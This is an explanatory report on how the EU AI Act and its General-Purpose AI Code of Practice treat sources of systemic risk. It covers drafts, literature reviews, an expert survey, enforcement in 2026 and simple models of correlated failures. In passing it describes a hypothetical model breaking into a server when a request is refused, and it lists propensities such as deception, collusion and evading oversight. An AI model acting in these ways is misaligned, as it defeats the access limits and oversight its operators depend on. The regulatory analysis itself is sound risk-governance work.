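# Deployment context and model characteristics as sources of systemic AI risk

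## Systemic risk in EU law and the sources providers are asked to consider

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has begun to apply in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as software that sorts job applications. One chapter concerns the models inside those products, and part of it applies only to companies that provide the most advanced models. Those companies must assess the risk that a model could do harm across the EU, which the Act calls systemic risk, and the sources of that risk.

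The most obvious source of risk is a model's capabilities, such as the ability to write working attack code. But a model with that ability may be fairly safe when a person reads each answer and much less safe when it runs unattended with access to a company's network. Risk can also arise when people can't find out why a model acted as it did, when it interacts with other AI models whose behaviour nobody planned for, or when thousands of products built on it share a known flaw, such as a tendency to invent facts.

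### Which models the rules cover

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other firms can build it into many different products. The legal definition in Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, uses a rough test. According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is about the computing needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. The test has exceptions in both directions.

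The duties fall on the provider, which is the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company places a model on the market by offering it there for download, through a cloud service or inside an app, wherever the company has its headquarters. A firm that builds someone else's model into its own AI system is a downstream provider. In the Commission's view, a firm that adapts a model takes on the model provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training.

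Article 51 then picks out a smaller class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve. To make the standard workable, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a copy of the law consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has that number, but the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

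A provider whose model meets the threshold, or will meet it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the same notification, it can challenge the presumption by arguing that the model is not as capable as the most advanced ones. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria it lists for this include the number of users, scalability and access to tools. Open-source models are not exempt from the systemic-risk rules.

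### The definition of systemic risk and the duty to look at sources

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's provider through downstream providers to the people who use their products or are affected by them.

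Article 55(1) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. The second duty, in point (b), expressly covers the sources of risk. Providers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (Springlex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024, reprinted from the Official Journal). This duty applies to risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use.

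Because the duty covers systemic risks "including their sources", a provider has to name a risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks, estimate how bad it would be, and work out which factors would bring it about. The verb "mitigate" also applies to sources, so the natural reading is that a provider may have to act on one, for example by limiting the tools a model can reach. The duty refers to "use" as well, so it covers harm that arises only after a downstream provider has connected the model to software the original provider never saw.

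Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they impose no duties by themselves. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110*, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life. Conditions of misuse also influence them, as do the model's reliability, fairness, security, level of autonomy and access to tools, how the provider releases it, and whether its guardrails can be removed. The recital also draws attention to the effects of interaction and tool use, including control of physical systems, and to single events that set off a chain reaction across a whole city, field of activity or community.

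Deployment context, interactions and known inadequacies, three of the four sources beyond capability, have some basis in the Act's text. The fourth is explainability, the degree to which people can find out why a model produced an output. The recital does not mention it, but the Code includes it as a source.

### What following the Code proves

The Act states the duty in a single clause. The detail is in a voluntary document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, the Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on), is only for providers of models with systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments for those providers,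 and its appendices list types of risk and their sources.

Providers can use the Code to show compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. The Code is not law. In *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, the law firm Paul, Weiss stresses that it is guidance on existing obligations and does not create or extend any. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the full document, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

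A signatory that keeps its commitments can cite them when the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, asks how it meets Article 55. But Samwald and colleagues write in the opening objectives that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The AI Office could therefore accept that a company had followed the Code and still find that it had missed a systemic risk. By contrast, under Article 55(2), which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reprints, a provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the obligations that standard covers. European standards bodies write these technical norms at the Commission's request, and providers may rely on a code until a standard appears. A company that uses neither has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

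A provider therefore doesn't break the law merely by skipping an item in the Code's appendices. Providers that haven't signed the Code must still assess the sources of systemic risk, and they should expect the Commission to ask why they left out any item on the Code's list.

### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Appendix 1.3 contains the list of sources. Samwald and colleagues define a source as any factor that might give rise to systemic risk, alone or together with others. An internet connection, for example, can be a source without itself being a harm. They call the listed items "potential" sources and the list "non-exhaustive", so a provider may conclude that an item plays no part in its model's risks, but it cannot assume that the list is complete. Signatories commit to analysing these sources while identifying which systemic risks a model poses, before they estimate how large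 each risk is.

The appendix divides the sources into three groups. The first contains fourteen capabilities, the things a model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The second contains ten propensities, the things a model tends to do, such as deceiving people. The third contains thirteen "affordances and other systemic risk sources". An affordance is something that a model's configuration and surroundings let it do, and the first one listed is access to tools.

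When an engineer asks a model to fetch some data and the server refuses the request, the model might break into the server. It would need a capability, a propensity and affordances to do so. The capability is knowing how to break in. The propensity is a tendency to try a break-in when the permitted route fails, rather than stopping to ask. The affordances are a live network connection and the ability to act without anyone's approval. Each calls for a different kind of evidence. Evaluators measure a capability by pushing the model to its best performance, and a propensity by watching what the model does when it could have done otherwise. They can often identify affordances by reading the configuration, without testing the model.

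The groups overlap. Tool use and autonomous operation are listed as capabilities, while access to tools and the level of human oversight are listed as affordances. This makes sense because a model needs both the skill and the opportunity, but a provider who works through one group at a time will consider the same hazard twice.

### The sources outside the model

Most of the third group, Appendix 1.3.3, concerns the deployment setting. Access covers tools, other AI models, computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure. Scalability refers to high-volume processing, fast operation and many copies running in parallel. The group also includes release and distribution strategies, the level of human oversight, and the number of business users and end-users, including people who reach the model through someone else's product. One item, the vulnerability of the social or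 ecological environment that the model may affect, does not describe the model at all.

Four further items concern attackers. Three are weaknesses: removable guardrails, a model that can be stolen, and poor infrastructure security. The fourth is the balance between offence and defence, including how many malicious actors might misuse the model and how capable they are. All four depend heavily on the release strategy. For example, a provider that publishes its model's weights no longer has to worry about their theft, but makes the guardrails much easier to remove.

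The Code's entry on explainability reads "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency". The Code doesn't specify how much explanation is appropriate, which presumably depends on the use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law for the public, explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring tool or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. That example concerns one applicant, but in a widely used model the same lack of explanation could hide a fault from the provider, the downstream providers and the regulator at once.

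The entry on interactions with other AI models and systems is equally brief. It does not specify whose models these are, so it can cover both copies of the same model working as a team and a competitor's model on the other side of a negotiation. The final item is inappropriate use, which means using a model for applications that do not match its capabilities or propensities. For example, a model that occasionally invents references may be good enough for brainstorming but unfit for drafting court filings. A downstream provider usually decides what the model is used for, which is one reason the Act also requires model providers to give those firms documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations.

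The Code puts the faults that make such a use inappropriate in a different group, propensities. These include the tendency to hallucinate (to present invented material as fact), discriminatory bias and "lack of performance reliability". Calling unreliability a propensity is a little odd, since an unreliable model just fails some of the time rather than leaning towards anything. But the Code defines propensities broadly enough to include it, as tendencies to exhibit certain behaviours or patterns. Interactions are split in the same way. "Colluding" with other AI models and miscoordination or conflict with them are propensities, while the fact of interacting is in the third group.

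The four sources therefore cut across the Code's three groups. The table below regroups the relevant items. The Code does not sort them this way, and some items could go in more than one row.

| Source | Related capabilities | Related propensities | Related affordances and other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Operating autonomously; using tools; controlling physical systems | None specific | Access to tools and infrastructure; scalability; release strategy; human oversight; number of users; vulnerability of the environment |
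| Limits of explainability | Evading human oversight; recognising an evaluation | Obscuring sources of information | Lack of explainability or transparency |
| Interactions with other AI models | None specific | Collusion; miscoordination or conflict | Interactions with other AI models and systems; access to them as tools |
| Known inadequacies | None specific | Hallucination; discriminatory bias; unreliability | Inappropriate use |

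### A tension between the definition and the list

The Act's definition of systemic risk is in tension with the Code's list of sources. Under the Act, systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and Samwald and colleagues repeat this in Appendix 1.2 as the first of three essential characteristics. Yet many of the listed sources, such as the number of users, the quality of supervision at a downstream provider, and the fragility of the society into which a company releases its model, are not capabilities or even properties of the model.

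Distinguishing risks from their sources removes part of the difficulty. The definition determines which risks count, while the list covers anything that might contribute to such a risk, and not every contributing cause has to be a capability. A fire risk can be specific to petrol and still depend on whether someone is smoking nearby. The Act's text supports this reading, since the definition itself mentions reach and recital 110 treats autonomy, tools and release strategy as influences on systemic risk. A recital in the Code takes the same position. It accepts that the chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, but calls for the assessment to consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, the other software around the model and the computing power available to it when it runs.

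Signatories must always treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A provider can therefore consider what in the deployment setting would make each risk worse without first deciding whether it is systemic.

Risks that arise from a model's inadequacies are harder to fit within the definition of systemic risk. Weak models also hallucinate and discriminate, often more than strong ones, so a provider could argue that the resulting harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities and falls outside Article 55. The best reply is that people give more capable models more consequential work and check it less, so the scale of the harm depends indirectly on capability. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and it needs evidence for each kind of use. In doubtful cases,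 the Code requires signatories to interpret Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and of Article 3(65), which contains the same definition. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in the summer of 2026 but left these provisions largely unchanged. Its main effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate part of the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus moved the date for many of those systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, points out that the law rolled back nothing already in force. The Commission's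 copy of Article 51 shows no amendments, and the Code open for signature is still the July 2025 version.

Model providers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Acting through the AI Office, it can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). In extreme cases, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A Commission spokesman mentioned this power publicly on 11 September (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

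The AI Office added 38 people for the start of enforcement, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, but that may not be enough. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

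The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls their title, "Simple request for information", misleading. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then, and that the requests show the office now expects the paperwork to be ready. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55.

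Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described some of the requests' contents to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how providers protect their models against theft, by people or by AI, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. It also asked how they monitor the way models are used after release, which concerns deployment context. Separately, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen said that not every provider of an advanced model got a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. By November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about particular safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A company that doesn't answer a formal request can expect a second one,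 and then a fine.

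## How the sources were identified in drafts, literature reviews and expert surveys

Knowing how an item got onto the Code's list of sources helps a provider that has to justify leaving it out. The Code doesn't explain each choice, so the available evidence is its successive drafts, two catalogues that researchers compiled from the literature in late 2024, and an expert survey from the same year. These are good evidence that specialists recognised deployment context, limits of explainability, interactions and known inadequacies as sources of risk, but poor evidence of how likely each one is to cause harm, or how much.

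### What changed between the drafts and the final text

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the chairs of the working groups for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice presented a first draft on 14 November 2024 as a foundation for further detail. That draft already sorted systemic risks by type, nature and source (DigiCon, *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft*). According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the second draft followed on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025, with around 1,000 stakeholders involved.

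*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) divided the sources into the same three groups as the final text: capabilities, propensities and everything else. The third group has thirteen items in both versions, but the items are not all the same. The table shows the main changes.

| Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 | Effect on a provider's task |
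|---|---|---|
| Group title: "Model affordances and deployment context" | "Affordances and other systemic risk sources" | Small, since most of the contextual items remain |
| Lack of explainability or transparency | Lack of *appropriate* explainability or transparency | The provider can argue that the explanations it has are good enough |
| Interactions with other AI models or systems | Almost the same wording | None |
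| "Model limitations, inadequacies, or potential failures" | Inappropriate use of the model | The provider must compare the model's faults with its likely uses |
| Technology readiness | No equivalent | One fewer prompt to ask whether a use is mature |
| Modalities, such as images and audio | Now a capability | The provider treats them as a skill to test |
| Scalability, listed as a capability | Now in the third group | The provider treats it as a feature of the setting |
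| No separate item | Poor infrastructure security | One more weakness to check |

Technology readiness meant how mature a technology is in a given application. A model might have been used for years as a coding assistant but hardly at all as a controller for a water plant, and under this item a provider would have had to consider that difference. The item on inappropriate use still covers part of this issue. But a new use can suit a model's abilities and still be immature, because nobody has yet learned how the model fails there.

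The rewording of the item on inadequacies has larger consequences. Under the draft's wording, a provider could list the model's known faults and ask what harm each might do. The final wording concerns a mismatch between the model and its task, so the provider also has to know, or guess, what downstream providers will use the model for. It can also miss faults in a model that generally suits its task. For example, a model might be good at reading medical scans but err on one group of patients. Using it to read scans isn't obviously inappropriate, yet the fault could affect every hospital that relies on it. The final text covers such cases elsewhere, by including discriminatory bias and unreliable performance in its list of propensities, but a provider that looked only at the third group would miss them.

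Adding the word "appropriate" makes the explainability item more usable. Nobody can fully explain any current advanced model, so the draft's wording applied equally to all of them, and providers could not use it to tell serious cases from trivial ones. With the new wording, providers can consider how much explanation a particular use needs, although a reluctant provider can also set a low standard.

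The drafters gave few reasons for these changes. The second draft includes boxes explaining changes from the first, but the box on the taxonomy covers only general points, such as a clarification that capabilities "are not risks in themselves". *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) describes the drafters' main aims as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text. The chairs' statement on the final version, reproduced in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without linking them to particular items. The drafters may have dropped technology readiness because a model's developer would struggle to judge it for every application, but this is a guess.

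The deletion of an item therefore doesn't show that the experts examined it and found it harmless. Keeping an item doesn't prove much either, because the chairs warned in the second draft that they might not yet have addressed the parts they had left unchanged.

### From risk analysis to risk identification

The drafters also changed when a provider considers the sources. The second draft split risk assessment into three steps. A provider would first identify the systemic risks its model posed, then analyse how each could come about and how large it was, and finally decide whether the level of risk was acceptable. It would consider the sources in the second step. The draft was inconsistent about whether this was required. Under the taxonomy, signatories committed to considering the sources, but under the measure on risk analysis, they only "may consider" them.

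The third draft still mentioned affordances and context under risk analysis. In the final text, signatories analyse sources while identifying risks. The chairs did not explain this move in either of their later statements. Their stated aim for these steps in the second draft was to stay close to existing risk management standards, and identifying sources early is common in that field.

The move matters most for risks that arise from how a model is deployed. For example, a model with no unusual skill at hacking or manipulation might be about to become the standard assistant in thousands of public offices. Under the second draft, its provider would have chosen the risks first and considered the number of users only when working out how one of those risks might unfold. Under the final text, the provider has to consider the number of users while deciding which risks are systemic, so wide reach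 can add a risk to the list.

The drawback is that the provider makes this decision early, when it has the least evidence. If it dismisses interactions with other AI models by mistake, it may never run the test that would have revealed the mistake.

### Two catalogues compiled from the literature

Researchers outside the drafting process were compiling similar lists at the time. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, searched three academic databases, one of them legal, for works that combined a term such as "artificial intelligence" with one such as "catastrophic risk" or "societal harm". They found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract and kept 112 documents, of which 86 passed a closer check. The team identified 13 categories of systemic risk in these 86 documents,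 ranging from loss of control to environmental damage, and 50 sources of systemic risk.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), working through the AI Standards Lab, wrote *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* for people who draft standards and codes. It contains short descriptions of risk sources and countermeasures that drafters can copy into their own documents, and the text is in the public domain so that they can do this. The paper arranges the items mostly by stage, from development to deployment and impact, and the sources are intended to serve as a checklist. It defines a risk source much as the Code does.

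Sixteen of the 50 sources in the taxonomy correspond fairly closely to the four discussed here. The table lists them beside a selection from the catalogue. Neither team grouped its items this way.

| Source | Uuk and colleagues | Gipiškis and colleagues (selection) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | Autonomy; limited human oversight; high-speed operation; centralised platforms used at scale; dependency on providers; automation bias; overreliance in critical sectors | Published models that nobody can withdraw; malicious external tools; unintended outbound communication; brittle physical environments |
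| Limits of explainability | Opaque networks; complexity that hides cause and effect | Overconfidence in explanation techniques; explanations that conceal bias; written reasoning that doesn't match the answer |
| Interactions with other AI models | Interconnected networks; unclear attribution when components interact | Correlated actions by financial agents; biased outputs that become another system's inputs |
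| Known inadequacies | Inaccurate information; biased training data; weakness against adversarial inputs; lack of ethical decision-making; algorithmic monoculture | Correlated failures in products built on one model; sensitivity to prompt formatting; answers that please users but are wrong; insecure code |

In the taxonomy, automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. Algorithmic monoculture means that a few models dominate, so when one of them fails, many products fail with it. Monoculture could just as well go under deployment context, since it describes the market around a model more than the model itself.

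Most of the other 34 sources are of different kinds. Some are dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to modify pathogens. Many others, including races between developers, competition between states and advertising-based business models, are largely outside any one company's control. The Code covers what a single provider can assess for a single model, which probably explains why few of these appear on its list.

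The catalogue is more useful on mechanisms. One entry describes a software agent that predicts the price of a commodity. Many other agents rely on its predictions, so an attacker who feeds it bad data compromises them all. Another entry describes a camera system for detecting traffic violations that stops working properly because the weather has shifted the camera slightly. Gipiškis and colleagues also count failed remedies as sources. For instance, some techniques for explaining image models highlight the edges of objects whatever the model is doing, so an engineer can accept an explanation that has nothing to do with the model. The Code's item covers only a lack of explanation, so a provider should probably add misleading explanations to its own list.

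### What a count of papers can establish

Opacity and overreliance are on a list drawn from 86 documents, so it is fair to conclude that researchers recognise them as sources of large-scale risk. A provider can't reasonably claim they were unforeseeable. But a subject may attract many papers because the danger is great, because it is easy to study, or because funders are interested. A count of papers can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't measure how probable or severe a risk is.

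Uuk and colleagues call their taxonomy "purely descriptive" and take no position on whether any source is plausible. Gipiškis and colleagues do not claim that the items in their catalogue are equally likely or severe, and they leave its users to assess likelihood and severity.

The number 50 is rough even as a measure of recognition. The taxonomy came from a self-described rapid review, with more thorough coding still to follow. Some entries nearly duplicate each other, such as those on misaligned objectives and indifference to human values. The entry "limitations in model generative accuracy" describes convincing deepfakes, which a model produces when it works well. The table lists the sources alphabetically and does not give the number of papers behind each entry. The search terms also favoured works about catastrophe or society as a whole, so the review could easily have missed an engineering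 paper that measured how often a model fails without describing the result as a societal risk.

Some of the agreement between the drafts and the two catalogues reflects their common starting point in the AI Act, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Uuk and colleagues used the Act's definitions and examples to choose their search terms and organise their findings, and the Code's drafters worked from the same law. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote with the Act's codes and standards in mind. Explainability is the exception, because both catalogues include it and this can't be due to recital 110, which does not mention it. The literature therefore adds most to the case for this source.

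### What 76 experts thought would reduce the risks

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) drew up a list of 27 mitigation measures from the literature, refined it with the help of a workshop in California, and invited 303 experts to rate the measures. Seventy-six (25%) completed the survey, and another 29 started but didn't finish.

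For each measure, respondents said how far they agreed that its use by providers of large general-purpose models "would effectively reduce the following systemic risks": disruption of critical sectors; negative effects on democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and harmful bias and discrimination. They could answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or choose "I don't know" or "not feasible". They were told to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised it. They also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together.

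Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information had the most support, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the risk. Agreement was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment and 62% to 87% for third-party audits before deployment. Almost two-thirds of respondents put these audits in their top ten. No more than 9% called any given measure infeasible. The paper's conclusion that at least 91% thought each measure feasible is a little generous, because respondents who didn't tick "not feasible" may have had no opinion.

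These percentages are not estimates of risk, since an expert can be certain that audits would reduce the danger of a biological attack and still think such an attack very unlikely. The instructions also excluded most of the reasons a measure might fail in practice, so the results may be too optimistic, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge.

The survey addresses the four sources only indirectly. Several of its 27 measures would change the deployment context, including limits on a model's autonomy and tools, release in stages, and a ban on high-stakes applications. None deals specifically with interactions between AI models or would require a provider to make its model more explainable, although one would let outside researchers inspect a model's internals. The experts therefore couldn't rank measures of either kind. In their comments, several thought that assessments before deployment would work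 better for concrete dangers, such as weapons or attacks on infrastructure, than for diffuse ones, such as damage to democracy, which is a reason to keep studying models once they are in use.

The sample was neither random nor balanced. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, while about 80% were academics or non-profit staff. With 76 respondents, a five-percentage-point gap between two measures represents about four people. The survey ran in August 2024 and covered models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the answers reflect what experts knew about a much earlier generation of AI.

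The survey's senior author, Rishi Bommasani, later became a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright. According to the paper, the work began before that appointment and was unrelated to it. Still, the field is small, and the same people often study these risks, advise on them and write the rules.

### The objection about fundamental rights

The most persistent criticism of the drafts was that they paid too much attention to speculative dangers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, agreed that the Code should weigh both likelihood and severity, but argued that the first draft's taxonomy neglected "evidenced current risks to fundamental rights" in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024).

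The second draft partly addressed this. One of the five risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic was large-scale illegal discrimination, such as a model passing on discriminatory patterns to many downstream systems. The draft also listed further risks for consideration, including privacy infringements, harm from malfunction or bias, and single points of failure where a whole system relies on a few models.

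The draft also set out the considerations behind its choice of risks. Some came from the Act's definition. Others favoured harms that are fast, cascading or irreversible, or that a few people can cause. The rest were practical: whether major international frameworks recognised the risk, whether a model provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. These considerations partly support the critics. A slow-building danger scores badly on speed, yet Uuk and colleagues describe systemic risks as usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident. Counting recognition by international frameworks also favours subjects that international bodies have already taken up.

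The third draft dropped discrimination from the compulsory list. Of the risks that had been compulsory in December, it was the one most directly tied to a known inadequacy. CDT objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the selected risks now included neither discrimination nor privacy, although the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights and recital 110 mentions both. The final text restored neither, so a provider must now decide for itself whether discrimination is a systemic risk.

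The chairs' final statement in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is directly about how many companies the rules should cover. In it, the chairs treat the link to high-impact capabilities as the core of the legal definition of systemic risk, and ask the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks with this link. On this view, discrimination by an ordinary hiring tool belongs under other laws, even if it is serious and well documented.

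CDT relies on a different part of the same definition, its reference to fundamental rights. That reference doesn't remove the need for a link to capabilities, so the chairs have the stronger legal argument wherever less capable models cause the same harm to the same extent. Their case is weaker where the harm grows with people's trust in more capable models. CDT described the safety risks as theoretical in 2024, before the safety incidents that the Commission has since raised with providers.

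## Theory of how a local failure becomes systemic

The drafts, catalogues and survey identify sources of risk, but they say little about how a fault in one product could harm people across the EU. This can happen in two main ways. Many deployments can share the fault and fail at once, or one system can pass its error on to others. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how each works.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

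The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that this definition is too coarse for deciding how to reduce a risk, and borrows a finer division from the study of natural disasters. The hazard is the source of potential harm, exposure is the people and things it could reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them. There is a risk only when all three are present. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure depends on how many people live nearby, and vulnerability depends on shelters and evacuation plans. A government can't prevent an eruption, but it can reduce exposure by forbidding building near the crater.

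The balance between hazard, exposure and vulnerability varies among AI systems. For a system that detects skin cancer, the main concern is the hazard, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. A recommender system, which selects videos or adverts, does little harm to any one user but reaches almost everyone online. A social robot for children or older people has few users and rarely injures anyone, but those users are especially vulnerable.

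Of the four sources, known inadequacies are the clearest hazards. Deployment context affects all three components, because tools enlarge the hazard, the number of users determines exposure, and human oversight reduces vulnerability. Interactions can create hazards that no single model has, and they widen exposure because an error can reach people who never used the faulty product. Limits of explainability mainly increase vulnerability, because people who can't find out why a model failed will take longer to fix it.

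A provider can therefore reduce a risk without improving the model, for example by limiting the number of users at first. Zanotti and colleagues recommend this for general-purpose AI, because nobody can list all of its hazards in advance. But they point out that some risks appear only at the scale of a whole society, so a small trial would miss them.

### When many deployments fail together

Suppose that n deployments use the same model and that each has a probability p of failing in a given month. The expected number of failures is np, whether or not the failures are related. What changes is how far the actual number strays from this average. Let r be the correlation between any two deployments, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each deployment contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds rp(1 − p).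 This gives:

variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. For 1,000 deployments that each fail with a probability of 2%, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | about 44 |
| 1 | 20 | 140 |

If the deployments are independent, nearly every month brings between 10 and 30 failures, and a health service could plan for that. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail in two months out of 100 and none fail in the other 98. The average is 20 failures a month in both cases, but the correlated case is more dangerous because harm often grows faster than the number of failures. A hospital whose system is down can send patients to neighbouring hospitals only if their systems are still working.

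Correlation also makes a good safety record less informative. With perfect correlation, the chance of a year without a failure is about 78%, so a provider could easily mistake a dangerous arrangement for a safe one.

Adding more deployments does not remove the risk of many failing together. If each deployment has a 2% chance of failing and failures are independent, the share that fails settles near 2% as the number of deployments grows. With a correlation of 0.1 between failures, the standard deviation of that share never falls below about 4.4 percentage points. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents, which are models that take actions as well as produce answers. It measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. For example, a shared fault might strike in 1% of months and cost €100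 per agent. The expected cost is €1 per agent per month, but the average over the worst 5% of months is €20 per agent, and adding agents does not reduce it.

The variance formula assumes that every deployment has the same failure probability, p, and every pair the same correlation, r. Real deployments form clusters, such as hospitals that buy from one supplier. Even when the formula holds, r doesn't determine the worst case. With p at 2% and r at 0.1, all 1,000 deployments might fail together about once in 500 months, with about 20 failures in most other months. But the same values also fit a pattern in which about 118 deployments fail in one month out of six and none fail in the rest. Experiments can measure how strongly errors correlate on average, but a provider also needs to know which faults its deployments share.

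Sharing a model can still be the better choice. If the shared model is more accurate than the alternatives, sharing it lowers p but raises r. Whether sharing is better overall then depends on how much worse it is when everything fails at once than when failures happen separately.

### When errors spread from one system to another

Suppose each faulty output reaches k other systems, and each of them accepts it with probability q and produces a faulty output of its own. One error then leads to kq new errors on average. If k = 4 and q = 0.2, kq is 0.8, so each round of errors is smaller on average than the last, and a single error leads to about five in total, counting itself. If q rises to 0.3, kq is 1.2, and the tenth round contains about six new errors on average and the twentieth about 38. If systems check their inputs somewhat less carefully, kq can rise above 1, and errors then grow from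 round to round.

Above the threshold, growth is possible but not certain. With q at 0.3, all four recipients reject the first error 24% of the time, and the chain eventually dies out in about 60% of cases. A provider that runs only a few tests may see every error disappear and conclude that the system is safe.

An error stops spreading when it runs out of new systems to reach. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the share of agents affected by an outbreak that takes hold in a large network with random connections. At kq = 1.2, that share is about 31%. Splitting the network into ten isolated groups would cut it to about 3% if the error starts in only one group, but an attacker who could plant the error in all ten would undo this benefit.

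The simple model also assumes that a system passes an error on only once. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models groups of language-model agents that keep repeating a falsehood until something corrects them. If each agent reads k others and a fraction d of the affected agents recover in each round, the falsehood grows at first when kq is greater than d. With k = 4 and q = 0.2, kq is 0.8, so an error that would die out in the simple model grows here if half of the affected agents recover each round (d = 0.5). Xie and colleagues fitted their model to experiments with four network layouts and estimated recovery rates of at most 2.5% per round.

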